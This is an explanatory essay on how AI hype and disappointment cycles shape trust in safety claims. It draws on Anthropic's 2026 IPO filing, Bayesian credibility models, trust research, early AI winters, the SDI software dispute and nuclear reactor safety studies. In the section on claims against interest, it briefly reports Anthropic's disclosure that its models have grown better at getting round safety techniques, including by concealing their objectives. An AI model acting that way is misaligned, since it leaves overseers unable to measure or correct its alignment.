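# How hype and disappointment cycles shape trust in AI safety claims

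## Promises, assurances and warnings: how one claim affects belief in another

People who develop or sell a new technology often promise more than it can yet do. These promises create hype, a surge of attention and expectation. When results come late or fall short, expectations sink again, completing a hype-disappointment cycle. Artificial intelligence has gone through several of these cycles since the 1950s. They matter for safety because most people cannot inspect an AI system themselves. People therefore have to judge assurances that it is under control, and warnings that it could do great harm, partly by the record of the people making them. In AI, that record includes many missed promises.

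The leading AI companies now promise, reassure and warn all at once. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on October 26, 2026. American law requires this document before a company first sells shares to the public. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the company's expectation that AI will transform medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", and its reference to "strict guardrails" against misuse such as the design of biological weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

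The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both predicted great benefits from AI and warned of its dangers. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public talk about AI, cites essays on coming abundance by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Both men also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls his earlier list of hoped-for advances and says he now wants to map out the risks.

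These promises, assurances and warnings do not contradict each other, because an AI system can be powerful, harmless under present precautions and disastrous without them. But listeners hear all three from people with something to sell, which makes it hard to judge how much each one should change their minds.

### The claims and their audiences

A capability promise is a claim about what a technology can do or soon will do. A safety assurance is a claim, usually by a developer or an official, that a system's risks are low or under control. A risk warning is a claim that a technology may cause serious harm. Listeners discover that these claims were wrong in different ways. A promise often comes with a date or a demonstration, so people can see it fail. An assurance may seem sound for years through luck until a single accident disproves it. If no harm follows a warning, the speaker may have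 been wrong or early, or people may have listened and taken care.

Companies also phrase their warnings, even the gravest, to suit customers and investors, who want to know whether the product will be worth its price. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's statement that development could outrun its safety measures, which might bring "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The statement presents these as harms to the business. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company tells everyone else very little about the risks to them. The risk section is much longer than Meta's, which took 15,600 words according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Yet after a close reading of the filing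 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk seriously, concludes that Anthropic mentions that risk only briefly and plays it down to sound like a normal company. Both criticisms can be right, since most of the risk section is about other things.

Regulators, unlike investors and the public, can demand evidence and set conditions. They do not always use these powers to test a company's claims. The cover of Anthropic's filing, for example, carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Members of the public bear some of the risk but have the least information. They seldom see the evidence, so they mostly judge a claim by what they think of the speaker.

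### Trust in a speaker and belief in a claim

Trusting a speaker is different from believing a claim, although surveys often treat them as the same. Eiser and White (2006) review the research in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* and reduce the grounds for trusting someone about a risk to knowledge, concern for the public, and openness. In their own surveys on mobile phones and contaminated land, scientists and doctors scored well, while business and government scored poorly. Belief in a claim is a judgment about the world, for instance that a given reactor is safe. A person may distrust a tobacco company and still believe its admission that smoking kills.

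Distrust can still affect how dangerous people believe something is. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people invented news stories about an agency and a local hazard. In the first two of three experiments, readers of stories about angry, distrustful public meetings rated the risk higher than readers of calm stories did, although both sets of stories gave the same information about the risk.

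People's behaviour can also differ from the trust they report. In the 2025 experiment *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI system that made errors for a period. After the errors stopped, performance and self-reported reliance returned to their earlier levels, but self-reported trust did not. A poll finding low trust in AI companies is therefore weak evidence that people think AI is dangerous or that they will stop using it.

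### A model with numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a warning should change a listener's belief, based on how often the speaker warns about dangerous systems and harmless ones. Suppose a listener thinks an AI system of a certain kind has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would be dangerous and 950 harmless. A careful speaker who warns about 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones would give 40 correct warnings and 95 mistaken ones. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at 40 in 135, or about 30%.

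An alarmist warns in 90% of the dangerous cases and 80% of the harmless ones. With 50 dangerous cases and 950 harmless ones, that makes 45 correct warnings and 760 mistaken ones, so 5.6% of the warnings are correct. The alarmist catches more of the real dangers than the careful speaker does, but a warning barely raises the probability of danger above the 5% the listener started with.

Assurances work the same way. Suppose a listener starts out 90% confident that a system is safe. A careful speaker calls 95% of safe systems safe, and 10% of unsafe ones. A promoter calls 99% of safe systems safe, and 90% of unsafe ones.

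| Claim and speaker | Belief before | Makes the claim when it is true | Makes the claim when it is false | Ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous", careful speaker | 5% | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 29.6% |
| "Dangerous", alarmist | 5% | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| "Safe", careful speaker | 90% | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 98.8% |
| "Safe", promoter | 90% | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 90.8% |

The ratio column does all the work. In the language of odds, where 5% is 1 to 19, the rule is simply

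odds after the claim = odds before the claim × ratio

so a speaker with a ratio close to 1 leaves the listener where they started. Credibility, in this sense, is how far a listener should change belief because a given speaker made a claim. Nobody has to lie for it to vanish. A promoter who sincerely thinks every product safe has the same ratio as a cynical one.

The percentages are illustrative. No one has measured such rates for AI developers, so a real listener has to guess them from what the speaker has said before on other subjects, including old promises.

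### What a missed promise does

When a developer misses a capability promise, a reasonable listener learns something about both the developer and the technology, and the two lessons support different conclusions.

A missed promise suggests that the developer exaggerates. Suppose a listener is 70% sure that a developer is careful rather than a promoter, and that careful developers miss 15% of their promises while promoters miss 80%. One missed promise lowers the listener's confidence that the developer is careful to about 30%. Before the miss, hearing the developer call a system safe would have raised the listener's confidence that it was safe from 90% to about 96%. Afterwards, the same assurance raises it only to about 93%, leaving nearly twice as much doubt. This assumes that a company careless with its promises is also careless with its assurances. That may not be true where the marketing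 department writes the promises and safety engineers write the assurances, but outsiders can rarely tell.

A conspicuous failure suggests that the technology may be weaker, or slower to improve, than it seemed. This weakens warnings of catastrophe, which depend on AI being powerful. Suppose the listener's initial 5% estimate of the danger came from a 25% chance that very powerful AI is near and a 20% chance that such AI would be dangerous. If the failure cuts the 25% to 10%, the initial estimate drops to 2%, and the careful speaker's warning now raises it to 14% instead of 30%. This can happen even if the speaker is a university scientist who never promised anything.

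Morris's framework sorts talk about AI by valence (whether it is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it is progressing). In this framework, AI Hype and AI Doom differ only in valence. Both assume strong systems and rapid progress, so evidence against that shared assumption weakens both. The same evidence strengthens warnings that AI works poorly. For example, if a diagnostic system falls short of its advertised accuracy, a doctor who said it would miss tumours looks more credible.

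Assurances of safety are also easier to believe when the technology seems weaker, whoever gives them. Belief in a safety claim can therefore rise even as trust in the speaker falls. Suppose the listener who now thinks the developer is probably a promoter also becomes more confident that the system is safe, going from 90% to 95% before hearing any assurance, because a feeble system can do little harm. When the developer then says the system is safe, the listener's confidence rises to 96.6%, slightly higher than the same assurance would have raised it before the disappointment.

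Support for regulation could therefore rise among people who conclude that the company's word is worthless, since they have a reason to want inspectors, or fall among those who conclude that the product does not work, since they see little to inspect. The overall effect cannot be calculated without knowing how strongly people draw each conclusion and which harms the rules are meant to prevent.

A broken promise can affect belief in other claims only if people notice it. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) says failures often go unnoticed in research funding, where researchers overpromise to win grants and afterwards the researcher, the university and the funding agency all prefer to record a success. Sobkowicz estimates that close to 100% of grants declare success in their final reports, but admits that the evidence on actual failures is circumstantial. AI companies face more hostile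 observers than grant holders do, but they too choose which results to publish.

### Claims against interest

A claim against interest is a statement that would hurt its speaker if people believed it, which makes it harder to dismiss as promotion. In the model, the promoter's refusal to call a system safe is such a claim. The promoter in the table says "safe" about 99% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, of which 900 are safe, the promoter declines to give an assurance for just 9 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones. A refusal should therefore lower a listener's confidence that a system is safe from 90% to 47%, while an assurance should raise it by less than one percentage point.

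In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger also called the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

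The extinction figure runs against the company's interest less than it first appears to. Calling a product potentially world-ending also implies that it is extremely powerful, and Ortutay observes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. If warnings attract customers and investors, a company has a reason to issue them whether or not the danger is real, so its warnings become weaker evidence of danger, closer to an alarmist's. The admission that there is no plan is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it reflects badly on the people in charge without making the product look better.

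Readers need to sort the warnings in a prospectus's risk section in a similar way. The law requires companies to list what could go wrong, and they may be sued if they leave a danger out, so the presence of a warning proves little. Some warnings are more informative because few companies would include them out of habit. For example, Nolan reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

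### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

So far we have assumed that the listener is an ideal reasoner. In the best-known experiment on how real people revise their trust, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that trust takes far longer to build than to destroy. He called this the asymmetry principle in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), and it has become a proverb in risk management.

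Slovic and colleagues presented 45 invented news events about the management of a nuclear power plant, some good ("careful selection and training of employees") and some bad (such as falsified records). Participants stated whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much. They rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the archive entry for the survey, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). The original article gave only the share of people who chose the most extreme rating. Eiser and White went back to the full set of ratings, which 103 participants gave on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad events lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good events raised it by 3.07. The good event that raised trust most was a local board with the authority to close the plant, while a year without problems was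 among those that raised it least.

Slovic's explanation was partly that an accident or a lie is a visible, definite event, while a day of safe operation hardly counts as an event. The Bayesian model reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a psychological bias. A badly run plant also gets through most days without an accident, so a quiet day is only weak evidence of good management. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) makes a related point about advice from machines. People who trust an adviser expect every recommendation to be close to the truth, so one that is far off contradicts their expectation. Those who distrust the adviser already expect scattered recommendations, some of them good, so a good one doesn't change their view.

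Later researchers accepted that bad news affects trust more than good news does, but disputed why. Most people in the earlier studies disliked nuclear power from the start, so bad news may have weighed more because it agreed with their views. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found in two surveys that people who already distrusted an industry reported less trust after both good and bad news than people who had trusted it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news outweighed good news only among the undecided.

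In the most direct test, described by Eiser and White, participants heard about the same six good and six bad events at either nuclear or pharmaceutical firms. The bad events had the larger effect for nuclear power, while the good ones did for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed more favourably. This evidence suggests that the greater effect of bad events applies to distrusted industries and undecided people more than to trust in general. However, Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, also report results consistent with this asymmetry among 393 student nurses.

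The effect of news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a standing policy. When Eiser and White split Slovic's items this way, bad events outweighed good ones by 5.10 to 2.50, but bad policies outweighed good ones by only 4.35 to 3.64. In a follow-up designed to test this difference, good and bad policies had practically equal effects (1.69 and 1.68 on a shorter scale). Judging by these figures, a developer who wants trust would do better to bind itself to a rule than to publicise a success.

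Openness may count for more than being right. In another of the experiments that Eiser and White describe, participants judged nuclear managers who had been correct or mistaken about a danger, and who had told the public or kept quiet. Correct and mistaken judgments did not differ significantly in their overall effect on trust. Secrecy did lower it, and the one outcome that damaged trust severely was a real danger that managers had missed and then concealed. (An openly admitted false alarm even raised trust a little, a result that bears on whether repeated warnings wear out.)

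All of these results come from questionnaires about invented events, usually one at a time, and people may misjudge how they would react to a real one. Eiser had surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. A second survey of the same people found a reliable but modest shift against nuclear power, and their earlier views still predicted their later ones well. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, a critical review of the field, adds that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group, and that most of the studies are surveys that provide little evidence about cause.

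In a follow-up study by White and Eiser, participants who read about a doctor wrongly judging a situation to be safe lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller degree, in doctors generally. Similarly, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.

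## 1956 to 1990: early AI promises, funding cuts and the dispute over missile-defence software

Researchers coined the term artificial intelligence in 1955 to win funding for a workshop held at Dartmouth College the next summer. Over the following 35 years, AI researchers twice raised great hopes and then lost funding and standing, although historians disagree about how much this happened the first time. Few of their systems could hurt anyone, so they promised a lot about what the systems would do and said little about whether they would be safe. The main exception came in the 1980s, when the American government proposed relying on software to stop a nuclear attack.

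### Promises with dates

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, introduced the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple patterns. This early neural network learned by adjusting the strength of connections loosely modelled on those between nerve cells. The machine was a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt's claim that engineers could build artificial brains that would make copies of themselves "on an assembly line" and be "conscious of their existence".

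Herbert Simon had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems. In a 1957 talk, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once, calling it "irresponsible" to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully stating what the words meant. Simon and his co-author Allen Newell defended their wording. In 1960 Simon went further, predicting that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation.

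The chess prediction came true in 1997, three decades late, but lateness alone did not ruin a field's reputation. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh points out that computer scientists also made overoptimistic predictions about graphics and databases, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed them. AI differed because it had few products to sell in the meantime, so its researchers depended on persuading a handful of government sponsors that spectacular success was close.

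### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

From the 1950s, American defence and intelligence agencies paid researchers to automate the translation of Russian scientific writing. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of chosen sentences well. A decade later, readers still found the output of general-purpose systems slow to read and sometimes misleading. In 1964 the sponsors appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to investigate.

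*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) describes how the committee first decided to judge machine translation as a practical tool, not as science, and so asked whether anyone needed it. The members found no vacant posts for government translators and more than 500 translators registered in the Washington area. One agency had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

The committee then compared speed and cost. Outside contractors took at least 65 days to return a document to the Air Force's translation centre. The centre's own machine system took 109 days, mainly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards. Unedited output avoided that delay but took about twice as long to read. Because every reader of unedited output lost time, the committee calculated that paying for one human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It concluded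 in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

The committee also printed translations from the 1954 demonstration beside recent ones and remarked that the older ones were more readable. It wrote that early results had been "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers the comparison unfair because the 1954 program handled only sentences its makers had prepared for, while later programs had to translate any text they were given. But the demonstration had already led sponsors to expect the same quality on ordinary text.

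ALPAC put government spending over the previous ten years at $20 million. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate for American research on translation itself, because ALPAC's figure also included computer equipment, foreign work and the committee's own costs. He writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. But he also lists projects that had already closed, at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

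The sponsors had begun to lose faith in machine translation before they commissioned the report, and two of the committee's members were former translation researchers who had also lost faith. The report did more to change minds outside the field. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". Hutchins (2014) also notes that the disappointing output had satisfied many recipients who needed a rough translation quickly.

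### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. After two months' work, he divided the field into three categories in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which the council published with replies from specialists. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and mind. Category B, which he called "Building Robots", was supposed to connect the two and make AI a single science.

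Lighthill found respectable progress in A and C, although results had often fallen short of expectations. He thought B had done worse and doubted that it was worth funding. One of his main technical arguments concerned the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten choices at every step must consider ten billion sequences to look ten steps ahead, and a computer ten times as fast lets it look only one step further. Methods that worked on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones, however much the hardware improved.

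John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, complained in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill mentioned many authors but no specific papers. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory did much of Britain's category B work, called Lighthill unqualified and hasty.

An introduction to the archived report describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The funding cut is well known, but its size is hard to establish. Williams (2024) reports that Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence was down to four academic staff by 1979, though lost grants were not the only cause. The university had also reorganised its AI groups in 1974 and given Michie a separate unit. Large-scale public funding returned after a review in 1982.

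Historians disagree about how much of this Lighthill caused. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) uses archival letters to show that the council steered the supposedly independent report before Lighthill wrote it. He also traces the criticism of category B to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further, saying that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. This local explanation fits a 1982 letter, quoted by Agar, in which Lighthill said that the "atmosphere engendered by my Report" had allowed the university to continue its main AI work while Michie moved to the sidelines.

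Many accounts also blame Lighthill for a worldwide "AI winter", a period of low funding and confidence, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh rejects this. American military funding did tighten, but Congress had passed a law in 1973 that barred the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, from supporting work without a direct military purpose. Congress was concerned about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War. Meanwhile, membership of the main American association of AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories may have suffered, but his figures show that many people were joining the field when it had supposedly lost all credibility.

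### Expert systems

The next boom, described in Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, came from expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The most cited success, XCON, began with 480 rules and worked out how to assemble computer orders for the manufacturer DEC. The company said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had co-founded three companies in the business, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested heavily. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which it sold to Congress by promising military applications such as self-driving vehicles.

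At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". In the worst case he imagined, autonomous vehicles would fail, start-ups would close and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term "artificial intelligence". His colleagues were already calling this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

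At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, partly because results had disappointed and partly because the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. Businesses found that systems meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules and the software that ran them, which few other companies could afford. Customers who had bought these systems could compare the running costs with the sales pitch, and the collapse came without an official report to trigger it.

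Scepticism could also go too far. By 1983 Elaine Rich was dismissing Rosenblatt's approach in two sentences of a leading textbook, saying that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met "with any degree of success". Researchers who kept working on neural networks called their work by other names, and in the 2010s their methods revived the whole field of AI. The missed promises of 1958 were good evidence that Rosenblatt's timetable was wrong, but they revealed little about what neural networks could eventually do.

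### How people received the early warnings

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in the journal Science that a machine might act too fast for people to correct it. Its makers would therefore have to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Wiener's examples included programs that learned to play draughts. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, published a refutation in the same journal within months. Samuel replied that machines have no will of their own and produce only what people have put into them. Hopes for AI were high at the time, so disappointment with the field does not explain why Samuel, a leading researcher, rejected the warning.

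I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, warned in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the century. His warning assumed very powerful AI, so anyone Lighthill convinced should have worried about it less. Lighthill listed Good among the people whose work or comments he had drawn on. But he traced the appeal of intelligent robots to a long literary tradition that included *Frankenstein*, and asked whether scientists were duty bound to satisfy the public's taste for them.

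Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, after the first disappointments. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He argued that people should never hand certain decisions to computers, even if computers became able to make them. He also worried about large programs already in use that no one fully understood. Neither concern depended on AI being powerful. ELIZA had fooled people even though it was crude, so evidence that AI was weaker than advertised was no reason to discount his concerns.

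McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". Other researchers seem to have taken its technical criticism more seriously. Haigh says in a set of lecture slides that AI researchers in the 1970s turned from general reasoning methods towards representing knowledge, partly in response to criticism by Weizenbaum, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and others. That change concerned how to build AI and didn't address Weizenbaum's moral question of whether to use it.

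These reactions come from a few prominent scientists, most of whom had careers in the field to defend. They do not show how the public or officials weighed the warnings, or whether anyone dismissed Good because translation programs had failed. Disappointment plausibly made his kind of warning easier to ignore, but Samuel's reply suggests many researchers would have ignored it anyway.

### Could anyone trust missile-defence software?

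In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), became known as Star Wars. Its computers would have to detect thousands of warheads, tell them from decoys, assign weapons and check for hits, all within about half an hour. Officials who promised protection were therefore also making the safety claim that software could be trusted to do this the first time.

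David Parnas, a software engineer who had often advised the American military, joined the programme's panel on computing for battle management. He resigned from the position, which paid $1,000 a day, on June 28, 1985, and submitted eight short essays explaining why the software would not be trustworthy. The journal version, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, appeared that December.

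His argument began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load, but a program can work for two inputs and fail for one between them. A large program also has far too many possible states to test them all. Programs of this size were too large to prove correct mathematically, and a proof would in any case have required an exact description of what the enemy would do.

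Engineers produce useful software by releasing it, watching it fail and repairing it. Parnas told The New York Times (1985) that this could not work for SDI. He argued that large programs need changes based on realistic use, and that "it is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable". The only realistic use of SDI would be a nuclear war, and nobody would have time to correct the program during one. He added that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". A country that did not trust its missile defence would keep its own missiles, and its opponent would build more because it could not be sure that the defence would fail.

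Parnas also rejected AI as a remedy, at the height of the enthusiasm for expert systems. He observed that programmers wrote these systems by adding a rule each time they found a case the old rules missed, which made the systems' behaviour hard to predict. Such unpredictability might be acceptable in a program for configuring computer orders, where someone can correct a mistake.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, accepted in *Summer Study 1985* that software had hard limits and criticised contractors for designing the weapons first and leaving the software until later. But it concluded that the task was feasible with a decentralised design, in which clusters of weapons would act largely on their own, with only loose coordination. Each cluster would need simpler software, and engineers could test small parts of the system and infer how the whole would behave. The Heritage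 Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a paper from a conservative policy institute, made a similar case, adding that a centralised communication network could fail all at once, like a string of Christmas lights. Parnas replied that the inference from parts to whole held only if the parts were independent, and that they would not be, because they had to share information about the same targets.

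Other defenders attacked his standard of proof. They said that no law of computer science rules out a reliable program that nobody can test in wartime, and that airlines fly aircraft nobody has tested in the worst conceivable turbulence. But engineers have long experience of how aircraft behave in milder turbulence, and no one had any experience of a missile defence in a smaller nuclear war. A simulated attack would test the software only against tricks its designers had thought of. In the Bayesian model, an unsound system might pass such a test almost as often as a sound one, so a pass should hardly change a listener's mind.

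Congress asked its advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, whose report *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* made the stronger claim that such a failure was "likely", and the programme's supporters complained about the coverage. In *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing* (1990), Congress's auditors at the GAO reported that the Pentagon had skipped a scheduled review in 1989. A new plan for small orbiting interceptors had also unsettled the design and the test plans. The auditors judged that a decision in 1993 to deploy the first phase would be "premature and fraught with high risk".

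Policymakers kept funding research but put off deployment, neither accepting Parnas's conclusion nor acting fully on the panel's. The research included a National Test Bed for simulations, which the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) lists among its programmes. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave up the space-based shield and turned to defences against shorter-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the decision is poor evidence that the software argument had prevailed.

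Later experience with Patriot, a smaller missile-defence system, gives Parnas some support. Unlike the planned SDI shield, Patriot had already been used in a war, in 1991, yet its software errors contributed to two attacks on friendly forces in the 2003 Iraq war. *Who Speaks for Science?*, R&D World's report of a talk by the historian Rebecca Slayton, mentions Patriot. Slayton has compared the SDI dispute with one over missile defence in the 1960s, in which computer specialists also spoke out.

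The sponsors of translation research could read the output, and DEC's managers could count the staff that their expert system's rules required. Both could see a promise fail and stop paying for it. Their reactions are weak evidence of how people respond when a developer calls a dangerous system safe. Only a nuclear war could have shown that the assurances about SDI were wrong, so officials had to choose between experts who disagreed. Parnas had given up paid work to criticise SDI, which made him hard to dismiss as self-interested but did not settle whether he was right.

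## 1954 to 2003: safety assurances in nuclear power and gene therapy

Accidents tested officials' and scientists' assurances about nuclear power and, a generation later, gene therapy, whereas no nuclear war ever tested the assurances about missile-defence software. In both fields, the people who vouched for safety had also promised the benefits. The two histories can therefore help show whether these people lost credibility because they failed to deliver, hurt someone, or hid what they knew.

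### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the American agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. His defenders later said he meant fusion, on which the AEC was doing secret research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, rejects this. Wellock found no hint of fusion in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning ordinary reactors, and he repeated the forecast.

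But Strauss had told his listeners that he was speaking for himself, and the power industry rejected the phrase. One utility president called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine Electrical World complained that the phrase would make electricity prices harder to explain. Critics still wrongly quote the phrase as a promise the industry broke.

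Utilities gambled that nuclear power would be affordable. They bought all of America's commercial plants between 1963 and 1975, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). The first of those plants were not finished until 1968 and 1969, so the earliest buyers had very little evidence of what a plant would cost or how well it would run.

### The damage estimate that the AEC kept back

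A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission called the probability "exceedingly low" but admitted that nobody knew what it was. Congress asked for an update in 1964, and because reactors had grown, the worst-case estimate rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021).

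The AEC looked for a probability that would make this number less alarming. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. With 1,000 reactors, that meant up to two major accidents a year. Another method gave odds so small that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered these estimates useless, and the agency did not release the update until 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

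At hearings on emergency cooling in 1972, opponents also accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. Congress abolished the agency in 1974, partly to separate the regulation of reactors from their promotion, and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Rivalries between congressional committees and plans for a larger energy agency also contributed to the decision. Still, the AEC lost its standing as a judge of safety before any American commercial reactor had released a significant amount of radiation.

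### How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the risk

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to calculate the probability and consequences of a major accident. The AEC's general manager hoped the result would "bury" the 1957 study. One commissioner, James Ramey, told colleagues, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

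No commercial reactor had melted down, so the team could not count meltdowns and instead broke them down into smaller failures that engineers had seen. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and traces back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. If either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is approximately correct when they are small. If both faults must happen, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided that the faults are independent.

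In an invented example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, and a burst pipe without cooling will occur once in 10 million years. But if a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire or the same botched repair, the pumps will fail together about one time in 900, making the accident almost eleven times as likely. Each pump still fails one time in 100, so the increase comes entirely from the guess about shared causes, for which there is usually the least data.

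The study put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. It then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, and concluded that most meltdowns would kill nobody. Only about one in 5,000 would quickly kill 1,000 people or more, so 100 reactors would cause such a disaster once in a million years. The summary gave the same odds for a meteor killing that many people.

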